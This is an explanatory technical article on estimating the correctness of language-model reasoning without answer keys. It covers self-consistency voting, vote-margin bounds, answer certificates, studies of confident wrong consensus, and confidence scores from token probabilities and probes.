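# Estimating Whether a Language Model's Reasoning Is Correct Without Ground Truth

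## What does it mean to estimate correctness without an answer key?

Ground truth is the correct answer to a question, or a verdict on whether an answer is correct, that comes from a source independent of the system being judged. When a large language model writes out its reasoning and an answer, the answer may be wrong, and usually nobody has ground truth to check it against. A person or a program still has to decide whether to pass the answer on, ask again, or give the model more time. Estimating correctness without ground truth means making that decision from indirect evidence, such as how often repeated attempts agree, the probability the model assigned to its own words, what the reasoning looks like, and how a second model rates it.

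### From one question to eight answers

A language model builds its text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats. A trace is the text the model writes to reach an answer, including the answer itself. Developers train reasoning models to write at length before they answer, often tens of thousands of tokens. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) represents such an output as a reasoning segment of some length followed by a final answer. This notation is useful because software can cut the segment short at any point and prompt the model for its answer.

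A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probability, so a token with probability 0.3 comes up about three times in ten. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single different word near the start can change the rest of the trace. A setting called temperature controls how likely the less probable tokens are to be picked. One complete trace drawn this way is called a sample. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, drew 40 samples per question from Google's PaLM-540B at temperature 0.7, choosing each token from the 40 most probable.

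At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs should be identical. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services still return varying text at that setting. The main cause, according to the passage Willison (2025) quotes, is that the number of requests a server processes together changes with its load, which slightly alters the arithmetic. No new information about the question enters between samples in either case.

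Suppose a user asks a model the same question eight times. Six of the final answers are 42 and two are 36. The correct answer is 36, so the majority is wrong. The system that has to respond has the eight traces but not the correct answer.

### Where labels come from

A label records the ground truth for one question, answer or reasoning step. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that comes with labels, so a program can do the grading. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes a typical procedure. The model puts its final answer in a box, and a rule-based grader extracts it, rounds numbers, parses algebraic expressions and checks whether the result equals the reference answer. Such a grader would pass two of the eight samples above and fail six. In ordinary use there is no reference answer, and users often ask the model because nobody has worked out the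 answer.

Some benchmark labels are wrong. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions across many subjects, and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or unphysical. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, on metal fatigue, required assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer was based on ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, so a model that reasoned well could still be marked wrong. Errors like these affect any accuracy figure for an estimator scored against the labels.

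### The answer, the trace and the step

Correctness can refer to the final answer, the whole reasoning trace, or a single step. A trace is correct if it contains no errors, and a step is correct if it is sound given the question and the steps before it. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) lists corresponding tasks for a model acting as critic: judging the entire trace, finding the first erroneous step, or judging one step on its own.

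These verdicts sometimes differ in practice. In one of the physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues used, the model had to say whether the last of three violin parameters goes up or down when the player fits a mute to the bridge. It answered "down", reasoning that an amplitude decreases. But the last parameter was a resonance frequency. The mute's added mass lowers that frequency too, so the answer was right even though the argument was about the wrong quantity.

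*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often solutions with a correct final answer contain a wrong step. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics read solutions by open models of the time and found wrong steps in 3.5% of the correctly answered solutions on grade-school problems (GSM8K), 18.8% on the harder MATH set, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the last two largely olympiad-level. The 2026 physics study examined 237 traces from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of these, 130 had a right answer and clean reasoning, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer with an error somewhere in the reasoning. Those 24 were about 16% of the right answers, a lower rate than on any *ProcessBench* set except GSM8K. In 22 of them, the error did not undermine the answer, because the model corrected or abandoned it, it affected only a side claim, or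 it was a numerical slip that left the conclusion intact. The other two lacked a valid argument for their answer.

These two studies don't support a trend, because their subjects and their definitions of an error differ. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error, whereas Yeadon and colleagues don't mark a plausible claim false just because the trace leaves out its proof. The figures do show that a label for the final answer is a poor substitute for a label on the trace, and that the size of the gap between the two depends heavily on how strictly a reader judges the trace.

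Labels also get less reliable as the unit being judged gets smaller. In a pilot for the physics study, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, 86% on whether the trace contained an error, and 43% on which step contained the first one. *ProcessBench* discarded roughly 30% of its solutions during annotation, mostly because it could not get three out of at most five experts to agree. It asked annotators only for the earliest error because there is no settled way to say whether the steps after an error are "correct". If a step computes x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be flawless and its results still wrong.

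### What the estimate is for

Different decisions call for different estimates.

- Choosing among answers. The system has 42 and 36 and must return one. It needs only an ordering of candidates for this one question; the absolute level of the scores is irrelevant.
- Accepting or abstaining. Here there is one candidate, and the comparison is with other questions or with the cost of a mistake. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, list the usual forms: flag the answer for human review, send the question to a stronger model, or withhold the answer.
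- Spending more compute. This is a forecast as well as a judgment, because it depends on what further reasoning would produce. *Conformal Thinking* separates two mistakes. A rule can stop while confident in a wrong answer, or it can give up on a question that more reasoning would have solved.
- Locating a faulty step. A location allows repair. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, had a panel of models mark defects in solutions to the 2026 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and asked the original model to retry the 877 flagged solutions. Given only the locations of the defects, it reached 71.2% accuracy; given a description and severity as well, 76.2%.

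### Two ways to score a signal

A signal is any quantity that a system computes, without using the question's label, to indicate correctness. Researchers evaluate signals on benchmarks, which have labels, most often with two measures.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines AUROC in the standard way, as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every score would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on their order.

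A signal is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right, so that answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. For example, if seven of ten answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right, and six of ten with a confidence of 0.6 are right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the ECE over all twenty answers is 0.1.

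A signal can score well on either ECE or AUROC and poorly on the other. In the physics study, 65% of the traces reached a correct answer. A signal that assigned 0.65 to every trace would have an ECE of about zero but an AUROC of 0.5 (ties count as half), so it couldn't separate the traces with correct answers from those with wrong ones.

The eight samples show how a reasonable signal can fail on a single question. If each trace's score is the share of samples with the same answer, the six wrong traces, which answer 42, score 0.75, and the two correct traces, which answer 36, score 0.25. All twelve pairs of a correct and a wrong trace are therefore in the wrong order, and the AUROC for this question is 0. The score can still be calibrated. If a six-in-eight majority is right three quarters of the time over thousands of questions, 0.75 is the right number to report, even though the majority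 is wrong on this one.

The AUROC also depends on which answers are paired. When the pairs come from different questions, a signal can score well by detecting which questions are hard, but that doesn't help in choosing between 42 and 36 as answers to the same question. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, the model's hidden states (the internal numbers it computes while writing) added little early in the reasoning to a baseline that included question difficulty, when answers were compared across questions. They still separated right from wrong answers to the same question, which a single pooled AUROC would have hidden.

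### Four lines of work

Researchers have developed four kinds of estimators, mostly separately. The first kind aggregates answers. Self-consistency, the oldest of the four methods described here, draws several samples and returns the most common answer. The second measures confidence from the model's probabilities or internal states. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes a score from the token probabilities along a trace, then drops low-scoring traces, gives them less weight in the vote, or halts them midway. The third determines when to stop spending compute. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) draws samples one at a time, calculates after each the probability that the leading answer will keep its lead, and stops once that probability passes 0.95. The fourth uses the structure of the reasoning. *What Characterizes Effective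 Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) turns each trace into a graph of steps and computes the fraction of steps that lie on abandoned branches.

| Line of work | What it observes | What it decides | Where the estimate of correctness enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Final answers of several samples | Which answer to return | In the count: the most common answer stands in for the correct one |
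| Confidence | Token probabilities, hidden states or the model's own statement | Which traces to keep or weight; whether to accept an answer | In the score: a higher value counts as a better chance of being right |
| Compute allocation | Vote counts or a confidence signal, while work is under way | Whether to stop or continue | In the stopping condition: a settled or confident answer counts as good enough |
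| Structure | Steps, and how they branch and connect | Which trace to prefer | In a feature of the form, such as the share of abandoned steps, that tends to accompany errors |

Each of the four substitutes for correctness in the last column can accurately measure what it is meant to measure even when the answer is wrong. For example, the calculation that 42 will keep its lead over 36 may be sound even if 42 is wrong. Feng and colleagues similarly note that a "failed" mark in their graphs means that the trace abandoned a branch, not that the branch's steps were incorrect, and that a trace can end in a wrong answer with every step marked successful.

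### Three senses of "without labels"

The phrase covers three situations, and papers do not always make clear which one they mean.

In the weakest sense, only the current question lacks a label, and the estimator has been trained on thousands of other questions that had one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, collected intermediate answers from reasoning traces, had another model compare each with the true answer, and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the verdict from hidden states. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) does something similar with text. Its training prompts end with the true "yes" or "no" on whether the response was correct, and that word is left out when the model is used. How well such an estimator works depends on how closely the new questions resemble the training questions. For one eight-billion-parameter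 model, a probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.82 and an ECE of 0.05 on that dataset. On the much harder AIME problems, its AUROC fell to 0.69, meaning it ranked answers less accurately, and its ECE rose to 0.25, meaning its stated probabilities were badly misleading. A probe trained on AIME itself had an AUROC of 0.80 and an ECE of 0.10 on those problems.

A second group of methods uses labels to set a threshold for a signal, though the signal itself may not need any. *Conformal Thinking* takes a validation set with known answers and an error rate that the user will tolerate, and searches for stopping thresholds that keep errors within that rate. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) describes a general method of this type, which uses a finite calibration sample to keep a chosen risk below a target with a stated confidence. The guarantee assumes that new questions come from the same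 distribution as the calibration questions. *LYNX* (2025), another early-stopping method, calibrates once on a general mathematical corpus and reuses the threshold on every other benchmark. Reusing the threshold is convenient but stretches the assumption, and the paper advises recalibrating on data from the target task if a stricter guarantee is needed.

In the strictest sense, estimating correctness without an answer key means that the estimator uses no labels, though the underlying model may have learned from graded answers. Gorbett and Jana pass one model's answer to a second model and measure how improbable the answer's tokens are under the second model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this measure reached a mean AUROC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. At 0.73, it still misranks about one in four pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer.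 Fu and colleagues set a confidence cut-off for each question from the scores of 16 warm-up traces for that question, without checking whether any of them was right.

Self-consistency also relies on a hypothesis instead of labels. Its inventors call it entirely unsupervised, though their prompts included a few handwritten worked examples. The hypothesis is that correct reasoning processes, however varied, agree on a final answer more than incorrect ones do. This is false for the question with the eight samples, but the vote provides no way to detect that, so the method returns the wrong answer, 42, which six of the eight samples gave.

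## When does agreement between samples show that an answer is right?

Self-consistency returned 42 in the eight-sample example because it uses only the counts. How well a count indicates correctness depends on whether the correct answer is the model's most likely answer to that question, and whether its wrong answers are spread out or concentrated on a few values.

### The method and its first results

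A simple parser extracts the final answer aᵢ from each sample i. The software then returns the most common answer, which is the a with the largest Σ 1(aᵢ = a), the number of samples that answered a.

Agreement between samples can help because different correct lines of reasoning can reach the same answer, while mistakes can lead to many different ones. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a cyclist makes two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. When PaLM-540B always took the most probable token, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled traces reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

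On GSM8K, voting over 40 samples raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%, and in most cases the first five or ten samples brought most of the gain. Variety in the reasoning seems to matter a lot. With a smaller model, LaMDA-137B, voting over 40 sampled traces reached 27.7% on GSM8K, while voting over the most probable trace from each of 40 orderings of the prompt's worked examples reached 19.2%. On a task that required joining the last letters of four words, the weakest model scored 0 with and without voting, since a vote can't return an answer that no sample contains.

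Wang and colleagues also found that agreement was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model has low confidence. This second use of the vote needs a stronger assumption, because voting can raise average accuracy even if the size of the vote is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right.

### Voting amplifies the likeliest answer

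The vote margin of a question is the probability that one sample gives the correct answer, minus the probability that it gives the most common wrong answer. As more samples are drawn, the answer with the most votes tends to be correct if the margin is positive and wrong if it is negative.

When a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability 0.6, the margin is +0.2. A majority vote is then right 73% of the time with nine samples and 85% with 25. If each sample is right with probability 0.4, the margin is −0.2, and the 16 extra samples lower the vote's accuracy by the same amount, from 27% to 15%.

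With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win a vote without a majority. Suppose it has probability 0.3 and the remaining 0.7 is spread evenly over 14 wrong answers, 0.05 each. Its margin over the most likely wrong answer is +0.25, so a large enough vote will almost surely be right, although 70% of the samples are wrong. Now suppose the correct answer still has probability 0.3, but one wrong answer has 0.4 and the other 0.3 is scattered. The margin is now −0.1, and the vote converges on the wrong answer. We therefore can't tell from single-sample accuracy whether voting will work on a question.

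Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, state this as a pair of bounds. Let p be the probability of the correct answer, q that of the likeliest wrong one, b the number of samples and m the number of possible answers. If p is larger than q, then

P(vote is wrong) ≤ (m − 1) · (1 − (√p − √q)²)^b.

If q is larger than p, then

P(vote is right) ≤ (1 − (√q − √p)²)^b.

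To prove the first bound, let D be the votes for a wrong answer minus the votes for the correct one. Each sample raises D by 1 with probability q, lowers it by 1 with probability p, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The wrong answer can win only if D is at least 0. In that case t^D is at least 1 for any t above 1, so the probability that the wrong answer wins is at most the average value of t^D, which is (1 − p − q + qt + p/t)^b. Choosing t = √(p/q) minimizes this average and gives the expression in the first bound. The factor m − 1 accounts for all the wrong answers, none of which has a probability above q. The second bound needs only one comparison, because the correct answer must beat the leading wrong one to win. The first bound is a form of a result proved in *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025). Li and Long add the converse for questions where a wrong answer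 leads.

Exponential convergence can still be slow when one answer leads only narrowly. In the scattered example, the first bound limits the chance of a wrong vote to about 0.0002 after 100 samples. In the example with a wrong answer at 0.4, the second bound only limits the chance of a right vote to 0.49 after 100 samples, and it takes about 1,000 samples for that bound to fall below 0.001. A vote can therefore look undecided for hundreds of samples before it settles on the wrong answer.

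Results from Li and Long give an estimate of how often the margin is negative in practice. They drew nine samples for each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of the MATH set. A wrong answer appeared more often than the correct one on 28.4% of problems for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and on 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For each model, these included 6.6% of all problems where the correct answer appeared at least once, and on the rest it never appeared. Nine samples only estimate the sign of the margin, and a limit of 1,024 tokens per trace may have cut some solutions short, so these rates are probably higher than stronger models would show on the same problems, but they are still large for a benchmark that isn't especially hard.

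### A certificate for the most common answer

When only a few samples are drawn, the most common answer may not even be the model's most likely one. If six of eight samples give 42 and two give 36, the model could still be equally likely to give either answer, since a fair coin tossed eight times splits 6–2 or more unevenly about 29% of the time.

This part of the uncertainty can be controlled without labels. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan treat the final answers as independent draws from a fixed distribution and ask when the leading answer is that distribution's mode, meaning its most probable value. Their procedure sorts votes into three groups (the leader, the runner-up and everything else) and runs two tests as samples arrive, the leader against the runner-up and the leader against the rest together. When both tests pass, sampling stops. The probability that the certified answer is not the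 mode is then at most a chosen level ε, even though the data determined when to stop. The number of samples needed is roughly

N ≈ 2(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² · log(1/ε),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two leading answers. For 0.6 against 0.4 and ε = 0.05, this is about 150 samples.

That guarantee does not cover whether the answer is correct. On both questions above, a sample is right with probability 0.3. In the scattered case, the correct answer is the most common, but the other answers together outnumber it, so the second test will rarely pass and the procedure will usually not certify it. In the other case, one wrong answer, at 0.4, is more common than the correct answer and more common than the remaining answers combined. The formula suggests that the procedure would certify this wrong answer after about 420 samples, with no error in the statistics.

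*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) certifies that a named answer is more probable than any other single answer, so a long tail of scattered alternatives no longer blocks the certificate. The main difficulty is that a rival answer may not have appeared yet. An answer with probability 0.05 is missing from 40 samples about 13% of the time, so the procedure has to bound how probable an unseen rival could be. On olympiad-level science problems where one model gave about 250 distinct answers per problem, the new method certified about twice as often as the older one at 1,024 samples. However, the user has to name the answer before sampling, and Ota and colleagues leave open whether the method would stay as fast if it certified whichever answer led. They also state that being the most probable answer is not the same as being correct, and that a system needs a separate signal for correctness.

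### High agreement on hard questions

Only data can show whether the most common answer tends to be correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer-science course had drawn from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The questions came from AIME, whose answers are integers from 0 to 999, and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Participants drew 50 samples per question under each of two conditions, such as two model sizes or two prompting styles. On average, 2.5 participants covered the same question and condition.

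Agreement correlated positively with the correctness of the majority answer in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. The full-size GPT-4.1 had the highest average agreement on GPQA, 0.89, but its majority answer was right only 48% of the time, compared with 52% for the mini version on the same task. At least 80% of the full-size model's samples agreed on 77% of the questions, and its majority answers to those questions were wrong 48% of the time. When the mini version was prompted to reason step by step, only 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

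Some of this agreement depended on an option's position more than its content. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions and found that the mini version's majority answer had the same content under every ordering for only 35% of them, compared with 56% for the full model. Accuracy also fell, from 0.50 to 0.29 for the mini version, though with so few questions the confidence intervals overlap.

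Ding cautions that participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and that nobody recorded the exact model versions. In a rerun on 48 questions with a recorded version, the larger model's samples again agreed more (0.89 against 0.82), though the two models were equally accurate. A small check on Anthropic's models, with ten samples per question, suggests that the link between agreement and correctness varies a great deal. Among answers on which at least 80% of samples agreed, 20% were wrong for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7. High agreement was therefore a fairly good sign of correctness for Sonnet, but it was again less reliable for the more self-consistent model, Opus.

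*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample on each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, using at least 64 samples per question from each of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but it raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

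The margin explains why these results are consistent. For example, a model might be right 10% of the time on each of three questions, where one wrong answer is more common than the right one, and 60% of the time on a fourth. Voting over many samples takes its accuracy to nearly 0% on the first three and nearly 100% on the fourth. Accuracy falls on three of the four questions, but the average rises from 22.5% to about 25%. Bahuguna counts any fall as harm, even one from 2% to 0%, so the headline rate shows how often the margin favors a wrong answer but is a poor measure of how much accuracy is lost.

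Agreement between samples did not identify the questions to avoid. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% in the middle agreement band and 33.9% in the lowest. Llama's majority answers were least accurate in the highest band, at 28.6%, but that band held only 35 questions, and Llama's single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A rule that trusted the first eight samples if six agreed, and otherwise took 64 votes, had an accuracy within 0.2 percentage points of always taking 64.

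The third version of Bahuguna's paper lists 24 corrections and disclosures. It marks three results about a method for predicting the best number of votes as unsupported, because repeating the analysis with different random draws did not reliably reproduce them. Version 2 had already withdrawn the claim that different signals fail for a single reason. The main counts are still supported. Qwen loses accuracy on 112 of the 198 questions, and breaking ties at random instead of alphabetically gives between 109 and 113. Bahuguna leaves open why agreement fails.

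### How much wrong consensus a fixed preference explains

Samples may agree on a wrong answer because that is the answer the model is most likely to give. Another possible reason is that something else links the samples, so that they agree more often than the model's answer probabilities alone would predict. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations using Ding's data.

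They took each set of 50 samples whose most common answer was wrong. From the other sets for the same question, they estimated how often the model gives the right answer and how often it gives each wrong one. Then they simulated independent votes with those probabilities, kept the simulated sets whose most common answer was wrong, and compared the average agreement in those sets with the agreement in the real ones. A ratio of 1 between the two means that a fixed preference reproduces all of the observed agreement.

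The ratio was between 0.81 and 0.93 on GPQA and between 0.59 and 0.78 on AIME. When the simulation spread wrong votes evenly over the wrong answers, it reproduced only 34% to 55%. Zhang and colleagues then collected new samples from five open-weight models under one fixed protocol, with four sets of 32 samples per question. In these samples, the ratio was about 1 for every model on both benchmarks.

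The gap on AIME may come from differences in prompts rather than anything unusual about GPT-4.1's errors. The open-weight runs all used the same prompt, but Ding's participants used different ones, so the preference estimated from one person's samples may not fit another's. When Zhang and colleagues let the preference vary from set to set, the simulation more than accounted for the AIME gap. They stress that their design can't separate the effect of the model family from the effect of how the samples were collected.

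I think the open-weight result is more informative, and the sampling procedure should lead us to expect it. For a fixed prompt, the software draws each sample independently. Errors are still correlated across questions because all the samples for a given question come from the same lopsided distribution. Drawing more samples measures that distribution more precisely but doesn't change it. The decomposition doesn't explain why the model prefers a particular wrong answer, which could come from its training data, the wording of the question or a faulty reference answer.

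### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Reasoning models might have better answer distributions, since they can check and revise their work before answering. Comparing different models can't settle this, because they also differ in training data and size. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoids this problem by using Alibaba's Qwen3 models, whose long reasoning phase can be turned on or off without changing the weights (the numbers learned in training). The study drew eight samples per problem in each mode from an 8-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter model, on five benchmarks with 1,171 problems in total. Samples from four models in two other families brought the total to 74,944.

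With the setting off, the Qwen3 models still reasoned before answering, writing about 1,400 tokens per problem on average, versus about 6,300 with it on. The comparison is between short and long reasoning, with everything else held fixed.

Althoubi's main measure, the collision index, is the probability that two wrong samples for the same problem, picked at random, give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

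C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

In the eight-sample example, all six wrong samples give 42, so the index is 1. If three had given 42, two 40 and one 38, the index would be (6 + 2 + 0)/30, or about 0.27, and the correct answer would have trailed by one vote instead of four. The table gives the average index for each benchmark and model size, along with the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right.

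| Benchmark | Model size | Collision index, reasoning on | Collision index, reasoning off | Under half right, reasoning on | Under half right, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.509 | 0.379 | 3.4% | 11.4% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.487 | 0.297 | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.263 | 0.141 | 17.0% | 79.8% |
| AIME | 32B | 0.193 | 0.096 | 13.9% | 78.7% |
| AMC (an easier contest) | 8B | 0.253 | 0.218 | 6.0% | 30.5% |
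| AMC | 32B | 0.594 | 0.163 | 4.8% | 31.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.771 | 0.650 | 33.9% | 47.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.744 | 0.609 | 27.3% | 38.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 8B | 0.748 | 0.601 | 15.0% | 21.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.771 | 0.590 | 11.4% | 18.6% |

The collision index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, with a median difference of 0.133. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the probability of all ten being higher would be 1 in 1,024. They aren't fully independent, since they involve only two models and the same five sets of problems, so Althoubi puts more weight on the simpler observation that the index rose for both models on every benchmark. Six of the ten differences have confidence intervals that exclude zero.

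Selection bias is a more serious worry. The index can be computed only for problems with at least two wrong samples, and a model makes fewer errors when it reasons at length. On MATH-500, the 8B model had 25 such problems with reasoning on and 117 with it off. The 25 could be problems that have a tempting wrong answer. Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems where both modes made at least two errors. One of the ten comparisons had too few problems left. In the other nine, the index was still higher with reasoning on, by a median of 0.124, so the difference in problems explains little of the effect.

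Althoubi also notes that reasoning reduced the number of distinct answers, for example from 522 to 339 over all of MATH-500 for the 8B model. This is weaker evidence, because a model that is wrong less often will produce fewer distinct wrong answers even if its errors are just as scattered. The multiple-choice results don't have this problem, because both modes chose from the same four or ten options and reasoning still concentrated the wrong answers on fewer of them. A fixed bias toward one option's position can't easily explain that either, because both modes use the same weights.

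On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed a quarter of the errors for both the four reasoning models in the study and the four others, although voting should help less when wrong answers agree more often. (Althoubi counts each Qwen3 model once in each group.) Accuracy rose by only 1.1 percentage points on average for the reasoning models, compared with 3.5 for the others, but the reasoning models started with error rates of 3.6% to 5.2%, and the others with 9.8% to 15.6%. The two Qwen3 models allow a comparison with the same weights. Voting removed 31% of errors with reasoning on and 32% with it off at 8B, and 29% and 30% at 32B. On the other four benchmarks combined, voting removed a larger share of errors for the reasoning models (16%) than for the others (9%).

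The explanation is that the spread of wrong answers affects a vote only when some, but fewer than half, of the samples are right. If more than half are right, the correct answer always wins, and if none are right, it always loses. In between, it can win if the wrong answers are scattered enough. Reasoning makes such a win less likely, but it also leaves far fewer problems on which fewer than half of the samples are right. Averaged over the ten comparisons, these made up 13.6% of problems with reasoning on and 36.9% with it off.

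The loss from concentration does seem to appear in that smaller group. Among problems where at least one sample but only a minority was right, the vote recovered the correct answer 6.7% of the time with reasoning on and 13.0% with it off at 8B, and 14.9% with it on and 20.1% with it off at 32B. There were too few of these problems to establish the difference statistically. Even if the difference is real, it amounts to about five or six fewer correct answers per hundred such problems, which an overall accuracy figure can easily hide. These results are for eight samples per problem. With many more, the vote would depend more on the sign of the margin and less on which samples happened to be drawn.

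Althoubi presents concentrated errors as the mechanism that Bahuguna could not find. This can be only part of the explanation, because agreement failed for Bahuguna's two models even though they have no long reasoning mode. A stable preference for a wrong answer, like those Zhang and colleagues simulated, is enough to cause this failure, and long reasoning appears to strengthen such preferences on the problems it doesn't solve.

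Agreement was still useful for ranking answers to different questions in both modes, and slightly more so with reasoning off. On MATH-500, its AUROC for the 8B model was 0.92 with reasoning on and 0.95 with it off. On the other four benchmarks pooled, it was 0.81 and 0.87. The 32B model showed the same pattern. These results are much more encouraging than Ding's correlations, partly because the pooled benchmarks differ so much in difficulty. On GPQA Diamond alone, the AUROC for both Qwen3 models in both modes was only 0.73 to 0.78.

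## What does a model's own confidence say about its answer?

A plain vote doesn't use the model's token probabilities, hidden states or stated confidence. If the model were more confident in the two traces that answer 36 than in the six that answer 42, a system that used these signals could overrule the majority.

### Scores from token probabilities

The most direct score is the probability that the model assigned to the text it wrote. For a trace of N tokens, this is the product

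P(y₁ | question) · P(y₂ | question, y₁) · … · P(y_N | question, all earlier tokens).

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as the trace gets longer. A trace of 1,000 tokens that each had probability 0.99 has a probability of about 0.00004. Researchers therefore usually take the geometric mean, which is 0.99 here, or average the log-probabilities, which ranks traces in the same order. Some use only the tokens of the final answer, because most words in a long trace have little bearing on whether the answer is right.

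These scores depend on the tokens that the software picked. Entropy uses the whole distribution at position i:

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ Pᵢ(j) log Pᵢ(j).

It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. Self-certainty, which Fu and colleagues credit to Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), instead measures how far the distribution is from uniform. With V tokens in the vocabulary, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution and Pᵢ is

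Σⱼ (1/V) log[(1/V) / Pᵢ(j)] = −(1/V) Σⱼ log Pᵢ(j) − log V,

and averaging this over the trace gives its self-certainty. The token confidence in DeepConf, the method of Fu and colleagues, drops the constant log V and keeps only the k most probable tokens:

Cᵢ = −(1/k) Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ log Pᵢ(j).

The minus sign makes the token confidence Cᵢ large when the runners-up are very improbable, which is usually when one token dominates. But Cᵢ tracks certainty only loosely, because it depends heavily on how improbable the unlikely tokens are. For example, with a vocabulary of four tokens and k = 4, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a token confidence of 3.5 and an entropy of 0.17. If two tokens instead have almost 0.5 each and the other two have one in a million, the entropy rises to 0.69, as it should when the model is split between two tokens, but the token confidence also rises, to 7.3.

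An average over the whole trace can hide a short stretch where the reasoning went wrong. DeepConf therefore averages Cᵢ over a sliding window G of, for example, 2,048 tokens and scores the trace by its least confident window:

C_least = min over G of (1/|G|) Σ_{i in G} Cᵢ.

One variant averages confidence over the tenth of the windows where it is lowest, and another averages it over only the last 2,048 tokens ("tail confidence"). Fu and colleagues had noticed that confidence drops sharply around words such as "wait" and "think again". On 30 problems from HMMT, a hard American mathematics contest, with 4,096 traces per problem, both variants separated correct traces from incorrect ones better than the whole-trace average did.

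### Stated confidence and probes

Stated confidence is a number, usually from 0 to 100, that the model is prompted to give along with its answer. It can be collected even when a commercial service returns only text. A related measure, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the token "yes" when it is shown a question and a response and asked whether the response is correct.

The hidden-state probes for GSM8K and AIME described earlier were trained on correctness labels. So was the network in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and Ran, 2026), whose only input is the last 2,048 token confidences of a trace. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) instead trains a probe to predict whether a second sample would give the same answer, so training needs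 no answer key.

| Kind of confidence | Computed from | Learns from correctness labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, entropy, self-certainty | Token distributions | No |
| DeepConf's window scores | The k most probable tokens at each position | No |
| Stated confidence, P(True) | The model's reply about its own answer | No |
| Network of Liu and colleagues | Token confidences near the end of the trace | Yes |
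| Ordinary probe | Hidden states | Yes |
| Probe of Zollo and colleagues | Hidden states | No, it learns from agreement |
| *Generalized Correctness Models* | The question and the response, read by a fine-tuned language model | Yes |

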